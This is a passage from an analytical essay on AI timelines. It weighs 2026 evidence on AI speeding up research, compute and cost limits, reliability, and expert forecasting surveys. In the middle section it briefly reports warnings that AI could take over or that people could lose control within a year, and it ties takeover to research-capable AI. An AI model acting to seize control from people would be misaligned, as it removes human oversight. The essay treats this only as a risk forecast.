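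But two measurements aren't enough to determine the shape of a curve. If the share follows an S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August, it passes 90% around the end of January 2027. If it rises in a straight line, it reaches 90% ten months later, in late November. Even 90% at AL4 would fall short of SAR, because people would still supervise the work and choose its direction. In September, Anthropic said that Claude hadn't reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

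METR also heard in its interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training without help.

People still contribute mostly ideas and research taste. The weakest part of the case for 2027 seems to be its assumption that AI will catch up on these as it improves at everything else. AECI mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR's new task results from November showed little progress on work that needs judgement, such as designing AI evaluations, which is a kind of AI research. AI's taste may improve suddenly once it can run and learn from many more experiments, but nobody has observed this yet.

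### Ahead of the story on one measure, behind it overall

Using METR's figures, Lifland and his colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But in August they had estimated that events were moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 16 months since publication had covered about 11 to 14 months of the scenario, so the real world was about two to five months behind.

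The August grade measures how far AI had come since April 2025 across many of the scenario's predictions, while METR's estimate is of how much AI was adding to the pace of research in the autumn of 2026. A company can be behind the scenario in total progress and still be moving faster than the scenario predicts for that date.

Still, it would be odd for real AI to be less capable than the scenario's AI at the same date but speed up research more, because the scenario's speedup comes from AI becoming more capable. One explanation is that the authors underestimated how much mediocre AI would help with research, which would be a reason to expect SAR earlier than the overall grade implies. The other is that METR's estimate is too high.

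The lead also depends on how total progress is converted into algorithmic progress. METR measured progress from all sources, including computing power, while the scenario gives figures for algorithmic progress alone. If half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and AI doesn't affect the other half, AI must make algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast to make total progress 1.8 times as fast. This falls between the 1.5x that the scenario's company reaches in early 2026 and the 4x it reaches in March 2027.

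The five-month lead is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but METR wouldn't be surprised by a result at the bottom of its range, where AI adds 0.24 to the total and algorithmic progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. The story's company had that much help in early 2026, so Anthropic would then be more than half a year behind it.

### What AI agents manage on real research tasks

The best evidence for later dates comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published how often AI agents succeed at their researchers' own tasks. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

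He compares these with estimates from benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon roughly doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a model's score gives an estimate of its horizon. That estimate is about nine hours for OpenAI's model, which is 33 times the length of the real tasks, and about six hours for Google's, which is 41 times the length. The original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

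If the real and estimated horizons both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. That delay is serious for a forecast of 2027 but not for one of 2030. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

Suppose that an AI researcher must complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours, with 80% reliability. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. AI would reach that level in late 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in late 2032 if each takes eight. Either way, SAR in 2027 is unlikely unless growth accelerates sharply or SAR requires much less than this level of ability.

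Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's task lengths reflect the time of a generally skilled programmer who is new to the material, and a specialist who knows it can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own researchers' time, 16 minutes on its scale could correspond to as much as 160 minutes on METR's, which would leave a gap of about threefold. For SAR, though, in-house experts are the right comparison, since AI would have to replace them.

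Short horizons are also compatible with METR's factor of two. OpenAI's agents succeed on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, far below 80%, but a researcher could start three attempts at once and keep the best. If failures were independent, at least one attempt would succeed 73% of the time. The benefit is smaller because failures tend to cluster on the hardest tasks, but running several attempts is still worthwhile when AI labour is cheap and a good result is easy to recognise.

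Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as their agents improve. Success rates for tasks of a given length would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability, and Naam's gap would widen even if progress hadn't stalled. This is hard to rule out because OpenAI's data cover less than a year and Google's cover only one period. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company hasn't published comparable figures. He blames Anthropic for that, with some justification.

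His results therefore conflict much more with a forecast of SAR in 2027 than with METR's estimate of the present speed-up. People can do research twice as fast with AI assistants that need constant checking, but to replace its researchers, a company would need AI that it could leave alone for weeks.

### Forecasts that events can check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has made two sceptical forecasts that can now be partly tested. One concerns Anthropic's official timeline. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning, among other things, AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt turned this into a more specific prediction and explained why he doubted it.

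So far his doubts look justified. If Claude matched the best scientists in most fields, Anthropic wouldn't still need people to make the most important contributions to its research. Mathematics is the exception. By late November, according to thezvi, Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The result is extraordinary, but a machine can check every step of such a proof, which isn't possible for the choice of which experiment to run.

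Greenblatt's other forecast has done worse. He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate implies about 1.8x from AI alone. His forecast could still be right, since the low end of METR's range implies about 1.24x, and the analysis that included all developers implies about 1.3x if AI's share is again 80%. But METR's central estimate would have to be far too high. So he seems to have been right that AI wouldn't match top scientists by now, but to have underestimated how much weaker AI could help.

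Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 estimate based on the human brain and now works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against that policy. The analysis should help check the redacted study, especially if it includes enough data for outsiders to recalculate the speed-up.

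Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave a more alarming forecast in November. According to thezvi, he followed three days of public lectures with an interview in which he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was on course for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until researchers had much better methods of alignment and security. Lifland likewise said he was very worried that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months.

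A takeover is a different event from SAR, but it would probably require AI at least that capable. A serious chance of a takeover by November 2027 therefore implies a serious chance of SAR earlier that year. Christiano's warning is a reason to prepare for 2027, but "potentially" doesn't specify how likely that date is. If no takeover happens by then, he could have been badly wrong or have correctly described a 10% risk.

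thezvi gave a forecast that is easier to score. He put SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 without any slowdown. He thought some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. His caution came partly from the noise in past measurements and partly from the mathematics of acceleration, where a small error in the growth rate soon becomes a large error in the date.

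He and the AI Futures Project disagree less than the November headlines suggested. If one forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 45%, a year without SAR would favour the second forecast by only about 1.4 to 1. How fast real task lengths and AI's contribution to research grow during 2027 should show sooner which forecast is more accurate.

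## Which obstacles could delay transformative AI by years or decades?

People who expect transformative AI much later than 2027 give three main kinds of reason, apart from deliberate pauses. Some think the supply of chips, money, power and data will grow more slowly. Others think AI lacks abilities that more training of the current kind won't give it. A third group doubts that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly. These arguments concern different milestones, so a forecaster can expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and a transformed economy in the 2040s without contradiction.

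### When the inputs grow more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's time horizons. They used much the same formula for research as the AI Futures Model, but counted only the computing power spent on experiments as research effort and left out researchers, whether human or AI. If a company also splits its computing power between experiments and training in fixed shares, the model reduces to one rule:

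future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the number of doublings per year. If computing power doubles half as often, so do time horizons.

The rule assumes that horizons rise by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in effective compute. Whitfill and his co-authors checked this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. They found that the relationship held fairly well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, with some levelling off at the top, but they didn't consider evidence from two families decisive.

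Under OpenAI's own spending projections, computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Applied to those projections, the rule gives an arrival date of 2033 instead of 2029 for AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. In the earlier illustration, the 80% horizon is 3 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months. If growth in computing power halved in January 2028, each later doubling would take eight months.

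| Required 80% horizon | No slowdown | Slowdown from January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | Mid-2028 | December 2028 | 6 months |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2029 | December 2030 | 18 months |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 | 31 months |

The direction of this effect seems right, but the dates in the 2025 forecast already look too late. The forecast assumes that time horizons double every seven months. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of about a working week in September 2026, which is only about two doublings short of a working month. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown starts.

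METR's study of Anthropic also fits the rule poorly, since progress there roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. The rule could still hold if Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments, but not if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, because the model leaves labour out. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that their forecasts apply only until AI research can speed itself up without more chips.

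### Toby Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks the current ways of turning chips into better AI are running out. Companies can use computing power for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, or for inference (running the finished AI for longer on each task). All three give steady gains only if the company keeps multiplying the computing power it uses. Ord explained in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that to halve the error that pretraining tries to reduce, a company has to double its computing power about 20 times, which multiplies it by a factor of a million.

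Reinforcement learning looked like a way around this, but Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that most of its benefit comes from teaching an AI to make use of longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody runs the AI. He compared two charts OpenAI had published of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Because the second gain is roughly half the first, matching the first would take another 100-fold increase, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning in total.

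Companies could still quickly increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the training budget. In February 2026, Ord thought there was room for about a tenfold increase before it matched pretraining, and perhaps another tenfold after that. If companies increased it tenfold each year, they would use up that room by early 2028. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with scaling perhaps half as important to progress as it had been since 2020. He didn't rule out companies finding a new way to use chips, as they had before.

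Benchmark progress sped up in 2026, which so far counts against the milder part of this forecast. Ord had partly allowed for this, saying that METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, which a benchmark that ignores cost wouldn't show. His main prediction concerns 2027 and later, so nobody can judge it yet.

### Does the cost of running AI matter?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used METR's chart of performance against spending to calculate each AI's price per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. Ord warned that the chart covered few models and that METR's estimates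 of OpenAI's prices might be several times too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that any given level of ability soon becomes cheaper to reach. Scoring 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, took about 43 million output tokens (short pieces of text) in April 2025 and 5 million that December. After allowing for a higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. It also thought Ord's figure of 10,000 rested on too little data, since OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more efficient.

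*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had come from using more expensive models.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. If they are, the affordable AI that most firms use would fall further behind the best AI each year. Suppose that the best AI costs as much per hour as a person today, that each year's best AI costs three times as much per hour as the previous year's, and that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of nine each year. An ability that appears in two years would initially cost nine times a human wage and take one more year to match that wage. An ability that appears in four years would initially cost 81 times a human wage and take two more years. AI that costs no more than a person would therefore advance at two-thirds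 of the speed of the best AI.

This delays the use of AI across the economy by a few years. It probably delays AI research much less, because an AI company will pay far more than a human wage for a result that improves its next model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month.

### How long can the money and power last?

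AI companies have so far been able to pay for growth partly because their sales have grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Adding the two removes the effect of Anthropic taking customers from OpenAI, but it doesn't correct for their different accounting. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

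These sales weaken the argument that investors will soon refuse to pay for more chips. But tripling every year can't last. You and Bye calculated that at that rate, the two companies' revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either the growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. You and Bye also saw a hint of slowing within 2026, when revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

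Power sets a similar limit. Suppose a company's largest training site uses one gigawatt, roughly the size of xAI's Colossus 2. Suppose also that its computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Thomas Kwa assumed in his model. If the work chips do per watt grows 1.4-fold a year, the site's power use must still grow about 1.9-fold a year. It would need about 22 gigawatts after five years and nearly 500 after ten, about as much electricity as the United States uses on average today. Spreading the work over several sites makes it easier to find the power, but doesn't reduce the total.

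Construction also causes shorter delays. In posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicted that no data centre would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that growth would then return to its earlier trend. In another analysis, Epoch AI thought a shortage of computing power for AI agents was probably near. It expected prices for the best models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller models, which were improving quickly.

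Training text is also running short. People have accumulated books and scientific papers for centuries, and one more year of writing adds little to the total. Companies can replace some of it with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can easily check success. The interview summary in Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, gives the contrasting example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one at a profit.

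None of these shortages gives a strong reason to reject SAR in 2027. They matter more for milestones that AI hasn't reached by about 2030, when growth in chips, money and power will all be harder to sustain. The AI Futures Model already includes some slowing, which accounted for about one year of its shift to later dates in December 2025. Eli Lifland's central estimates at the time implied that AI research couldn't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, so a shortage could also lengthen the time between SAR and superintelligence.

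### Learning on the job

Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to build up skill on the job as people do. A new employee may be little help in the first week and indispensable after six months, because she remembers corrections and learns how the office works. A language model can read notes from earlier tasks, but its parameters normally stay fixed once a company releases it.

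Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, used this to explain why his timelines were longer than many of his guests'. In a thread reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by thezvi, he argued that large companies hadn't reorganised their work around AI because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of it, not because their managers were stodgy. He doubted that the AI of the time would transform the economy, even if AI progress stopped and firms had years to adapt.

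Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, based a second argument on the fact that AI companies were training many separate skills into their models in advance. He thought this would be a waste of effort if an AI that could learn each skill on the job, as a person does, were close.

This is a good argument against assuming that current training leads straight to a humanlike worker, but a weaker one against assuming that it leads to automated AI research. An AI company can record how its agents work, keep the successful attempts and use them to train the next model. A system that learns only when its maker retrains it might still learn fast enough for a job inside that company. Anthropic, for example, finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. An accountant's office or a hospital has less data, stricter privacy rules and no training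 team. Poor continual learning should therefore delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which must do nearly all cognitive work, more than it delays SAR.

Patel's own timeline has since shortened, so citing him for the view that AGI is distant is out of date. In December 2025 he called himself moderately pessimistic about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. By November 2026, according to thezvi, he expected superintelligence by 2030.

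### Karpathy's change of mind

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported that he considered his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions and that he dismissed some AI output as "slop". Part of the disagreement came from his demanding idea of an agent. Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern one would hire.

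Two months later, Karpathy was calling coding agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). He joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). The Decoder reported that he would set up a group there to use Claude to speed up pretraining research.

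He was clearly wrong about how soon coding agents would be useful, and he said so. Admitting this doesn't withdraw his ten-year estimate, because a tool can transform programming and still fall short of an intern who remembers last week's mistakes. But he is now working on the loop that could make his estimate obsolete, so his 2025 interview is poor evidence of what he would say about 2027.

### How much does reliability add?

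An agent that works half the time is useful to someone who can check its output and much less so to someone who can't. Ord suggested a simple way to think about this. If an AI has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, measured in human working time, then

chance of success = (1/2)^(t / h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A task has to be about 70 times shorter for the chance of success to rise from 50% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours would correspond to 35 minutes at 99%.

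METR's data suggest more unexpected failures on short tasks. With the curve that fits GPT-5's results, a task has to be about 300 times shorter for 99% reliability, which leaves Astra with 8 minutes. In Tremlett and Ord's thread, Ord credited the essayist Gus Hamilton with showing that an AI's chance of failing per minute falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of the 99% horizon differs from METR's by a factor of 20, so the figure is very uncertain.

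At four months per doubling, a factor of 70 takes about two years to make up and a factor of 300 takes almost three. So requiring 99% reliability delays a milestone by years rather than decades, if the whole curve keeps shifting at its present speed. The curve may be shifting more slowly on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where Naam found much shorter horizons than on benchmarks.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, long argued that language models were inherently unreliable. They write one token at a time, and if each token has some fixed chance of making the answer wrong, a long answer will almost certainly be wrong. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens would have almost none. Models that work for days have badly weakened this argument, because although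 they make mistakes, they also run tests, detect failures and go back to correct them.

LeCun's broader claim, which has held up longer, is that an AI trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves, and that human-level intelligence needs systems that can predict the results of their actions. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still didn't consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. Successes in mathematics and coding don't settle the question, because neither requires much physical understanding. If he is right, progress in robotics and laboratory work could lag far behind progress in those fields. SAR might hardly be affected, since most AI research takes place on a computer.

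### Common sense and work that nobody can check

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks copy patterns and fail when a problem differs from their training data. He wants to combine the networks with software that manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. In September 2026 he was still disputing that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión.

Some failures that critics cited as evidence have mostly disappeared. SimpleBench is a set of reasoning questions that people find easy but AI used to get wrong, even when it could do graduate-level mathematics. In March, Kirgis (2026) reported in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that the first models had reached roughly human level, about double the scores of a year and a half earlier. He warned that companies can train for such tests in ways that don't carry over to other tasks. Even so, it is hard to maintain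 that neural networks could never do this kind of reasoning.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to describe as copying. Marcus could fairly point out that the kind of rule-following software he favours checked the proof. If AI gets its best results when paired with a checker, he was partly right about the design and too pessimistic about what neural networks could contribute to it.

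AI has improved much less at work that has no checker to verify the results. In the November 2026 post where he reported a stream of new proofs, thezvi still found AI remarkably bad at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, he judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. These are one heavy user's opinions, but they agree with METR's finding that AI made little progress on tasks that need judgement.

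Ord gives two reasons to expect this gap to last. First, reinforcement learning has mostly improved AI at tasks that a computer can score, and researchers have little theory of how AI would become superhuman at anything else. Second, AI keeps mastering benchmarks that people had thought were close to the final test, and then another missing ability becomes apparent. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks there may be one more missing ability or ten. If each took a year to master and they had to come in sequence, ten would take nine years longer than one, and no existing benchmark could show which number was right.

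For SAR, the missing ability that matters most is research taste, which remains the strongest technical reason to doubt 2027.

### Why the economy may change slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. They distinguish four steps, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen: inventing new AI methods, building useful products, getting people and firms to use them, and the slower process of reorganising work around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

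Delays will probably be longest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system on its own patients, train its staff and decide who is liable for errors. A more intelligent AI might help with the paperwork, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients to a week.

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If that share followed an S-curve through those two points, it would reach half of all firms in late 2029 and 90% in 2035. Two points can't establish a curve, though, and the survey counts a firm where one employee consults a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated half its work.

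In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of managers said AI had had some effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as a year earlier. That suggests many firms use AI without gaining much from it, but competition could also be forcing firms to pass their savings on to customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a survey with a more impressive result, that half of employed AI users used it for work, but this figure leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI.

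OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in about eight months, while the share of American firms using AI in the Census figures grew by about a fifth. Much of the revenue comes from consumers and from abroad, but existing customers have probably also been using AI far more heavily, which a count of firms doesn't measure.

Ord adds a reason why adoption might stay slow even after a breakthrough. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. Running a large company takes knowledge of its people and of rare events such as recessions, and even a million copies of an AI can't experience a recession that hasn't happened. In Wiblin's summary, Ord estimates that the AI might need six months of experience to do some senior jobs well and as much as 20 years for others. Using simulations and pooling experience between copies could shorten that time.

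His median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than 100. He defines it partly as AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of science, so his date isn't directly comparable with a forecast of economic change.

### Erdil's case for several decades

In April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI, gave dates of 2045 or later for transformative AI. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they doubted that AI research alone could set off an intelligence explosion, and thought that transforming the economy would also take more hardware and many complementary innovations. They still discussed explosive economic growth as an eventual effect.

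A date like that is possible even without a technical barrier. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, as in Kwa's model, and then only triples each year because growth in chips slows sharply and algorithmic progress slows with it.

| Further growth in effective compute needed | Growth stays at 13-fold a year | Growth falls to threefold after 2030 |
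|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | Mid-2030 | Mid-2030 |
| A million-fold | Spring 2032 | Early 2034 |
| 100 million-fold | Early 2034 | Mid-2038 |
| A trillion-fold | Late 2037 | Late 2046 |

Under these invented assumptions, full automation would arrive in the mid-2040s only if it needed close to a trillion times today's effective compute. Nobody can rule that out, because nobody knows how much it needs. But even with the slowdown, effective compute would grow two-million-fold from its January 2026 level by the early 2030s, which is the increase required in Kwa's model.

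Erdil's doubt about AI speeding up research is now the weakest part of his case. He and Besiroglu gave their dates more than a year before METR's study of Anthropic. An acceleration caused mostly by AI should move some probability away from the 2040s, though it doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### Research inside a few companies

Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily hold back an AI company that automates its own research. The company already owns the code, the chips and the records of past experiments. It can give an agent a task the day after training it, without waiting for customers or, in most cases, a regulator. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic within a year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. The Census figures are therefore very weak evidence about whether SAR will arrive in 2027.

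The company still needs money from outside. If customers stopped buying more AI, it would struggle to pay for the next generation of chips, so slow adoption would also delay research. Given how revenue grew in 2026, such a delay is unlikely before 2028, but it could matter a great deal to a forecast for 2035.

So Lifland and colleagues could be right about SAR while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals and factories, but they would disagree about what comes next. If automated research soon produced TED-AI, firms could hire something much closer to a ready-made worker, and they would have to reorganise less than factory owners did when they installed electric motors. New companies staffed mainly by AI could also compete with old ones that refused to change.

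There would be enough chips to run AI agents on a large scale. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, based on the best models. For comparison, the United States has roughly 160 million workers. Whether those agents were put to work would then depend mostly on how well they did unfamiliar jobs and how much managers, courts and customers trusted them.

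## Why do expert panels and forecasting platforms give later dates?

*AI 2027* now forecasts that AI will take over AI research in 2027. Larger groups of forecasters mostly give later dates, some decades later, but usually for a different event. The table shows the main examples. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later.

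| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
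| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | The first "general AI system" | October 2032 |

All of these people answered before METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, so their dates don't reflect the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to return to a 2027 forecast.

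### What the 2050 median leaves out

Panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) answered in two steps. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave dates for this, assuming it would happen. The median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier.

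Multiplying those chances by 80% gives an unconditional forecast for AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability passes 50% in about 2057, so the experts' unconditional median is later than the headline date of 2050. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. The 2050 date alone also doesn't show that the forecast gives AGI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within 13 years.

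FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. TED-AI has to be more skilled, because it must match top experts, but FRI's definition is harder to meet in most other respects. TED-AI only has to be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs, whereas a single profession that AI couldn't master would rule out FRI's AGI. A company could also run TED-AI in its own data centres for a year before it sold access, brought down the price and convinced most of the panel.

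SAR is much narrower, since it involves one occupation inside one company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A panelist could accept that date and still expect FRI's AGI in the 2040s if they thought automated research wouldn't quickly produce AI that could do everything else.

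The wording about agreement caused a mistake in an earlier round. FRI asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that these are different quantities. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her median forecast for the share is 5%, because slower progress is more likely, and reading that as her probability of rapid progress would be badly wrong. FRI corrected the wording but said its main findings stood. The AGI question avoids this error by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still measures when experts agree that AGI exists, and they could argue for years about whether a system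 qualifies.

The panel seems to consider transformative AI more likely than AGI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, experts gave an average chance of 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% is a median, and a few high estimates can raise an average while hardly moving a median. But the answers are also consistent with AI transforming society while there are still a few desk jobs it can't do.

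### Tasks and occupations

Wording had an even larger effect in AI Impacts' survey. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports a median of 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can take over every occupation. The gap was wider in the 2023 survey, where the dates were 2047 and 2116.

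A gap of 56 years is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks. If a machine can do every part of a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon, it can do the job. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because the definition in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi wondered whether researchers really expected AI that did everything better than people to go unused for generations, and suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard.

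AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap. One plausible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of small, tidy pieces of work, while "every occupation" makes them think of the job they find hardest to imagine a machine doing. If so, a typical respondent's true view may not match either date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts reanalysis of earlier answers, combined the two questions and found that people had reported the task result far more widely. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' forecast is also using only the task result. The midpoint between the two dates is 2070, although nothing shows that it is right.

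Both milestones also include physical work, which TED-AI doesn't. Forecasts for both are conditional on science continuing without major disruption. This condition resembles the AI Futures Project's assumption of no deliberate slowdown, but it also excludes disasters such as a large war.

A looser definition gives much earlier dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. Together, these groups make up about two-thirds of the sample. The sample is small and may not resemble AI Impacts' respondents, but the definition probably matters a great deal, because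 AI could do a "wide range" of tasks well while still doing others badly.

### Metaculus is closer than it looks

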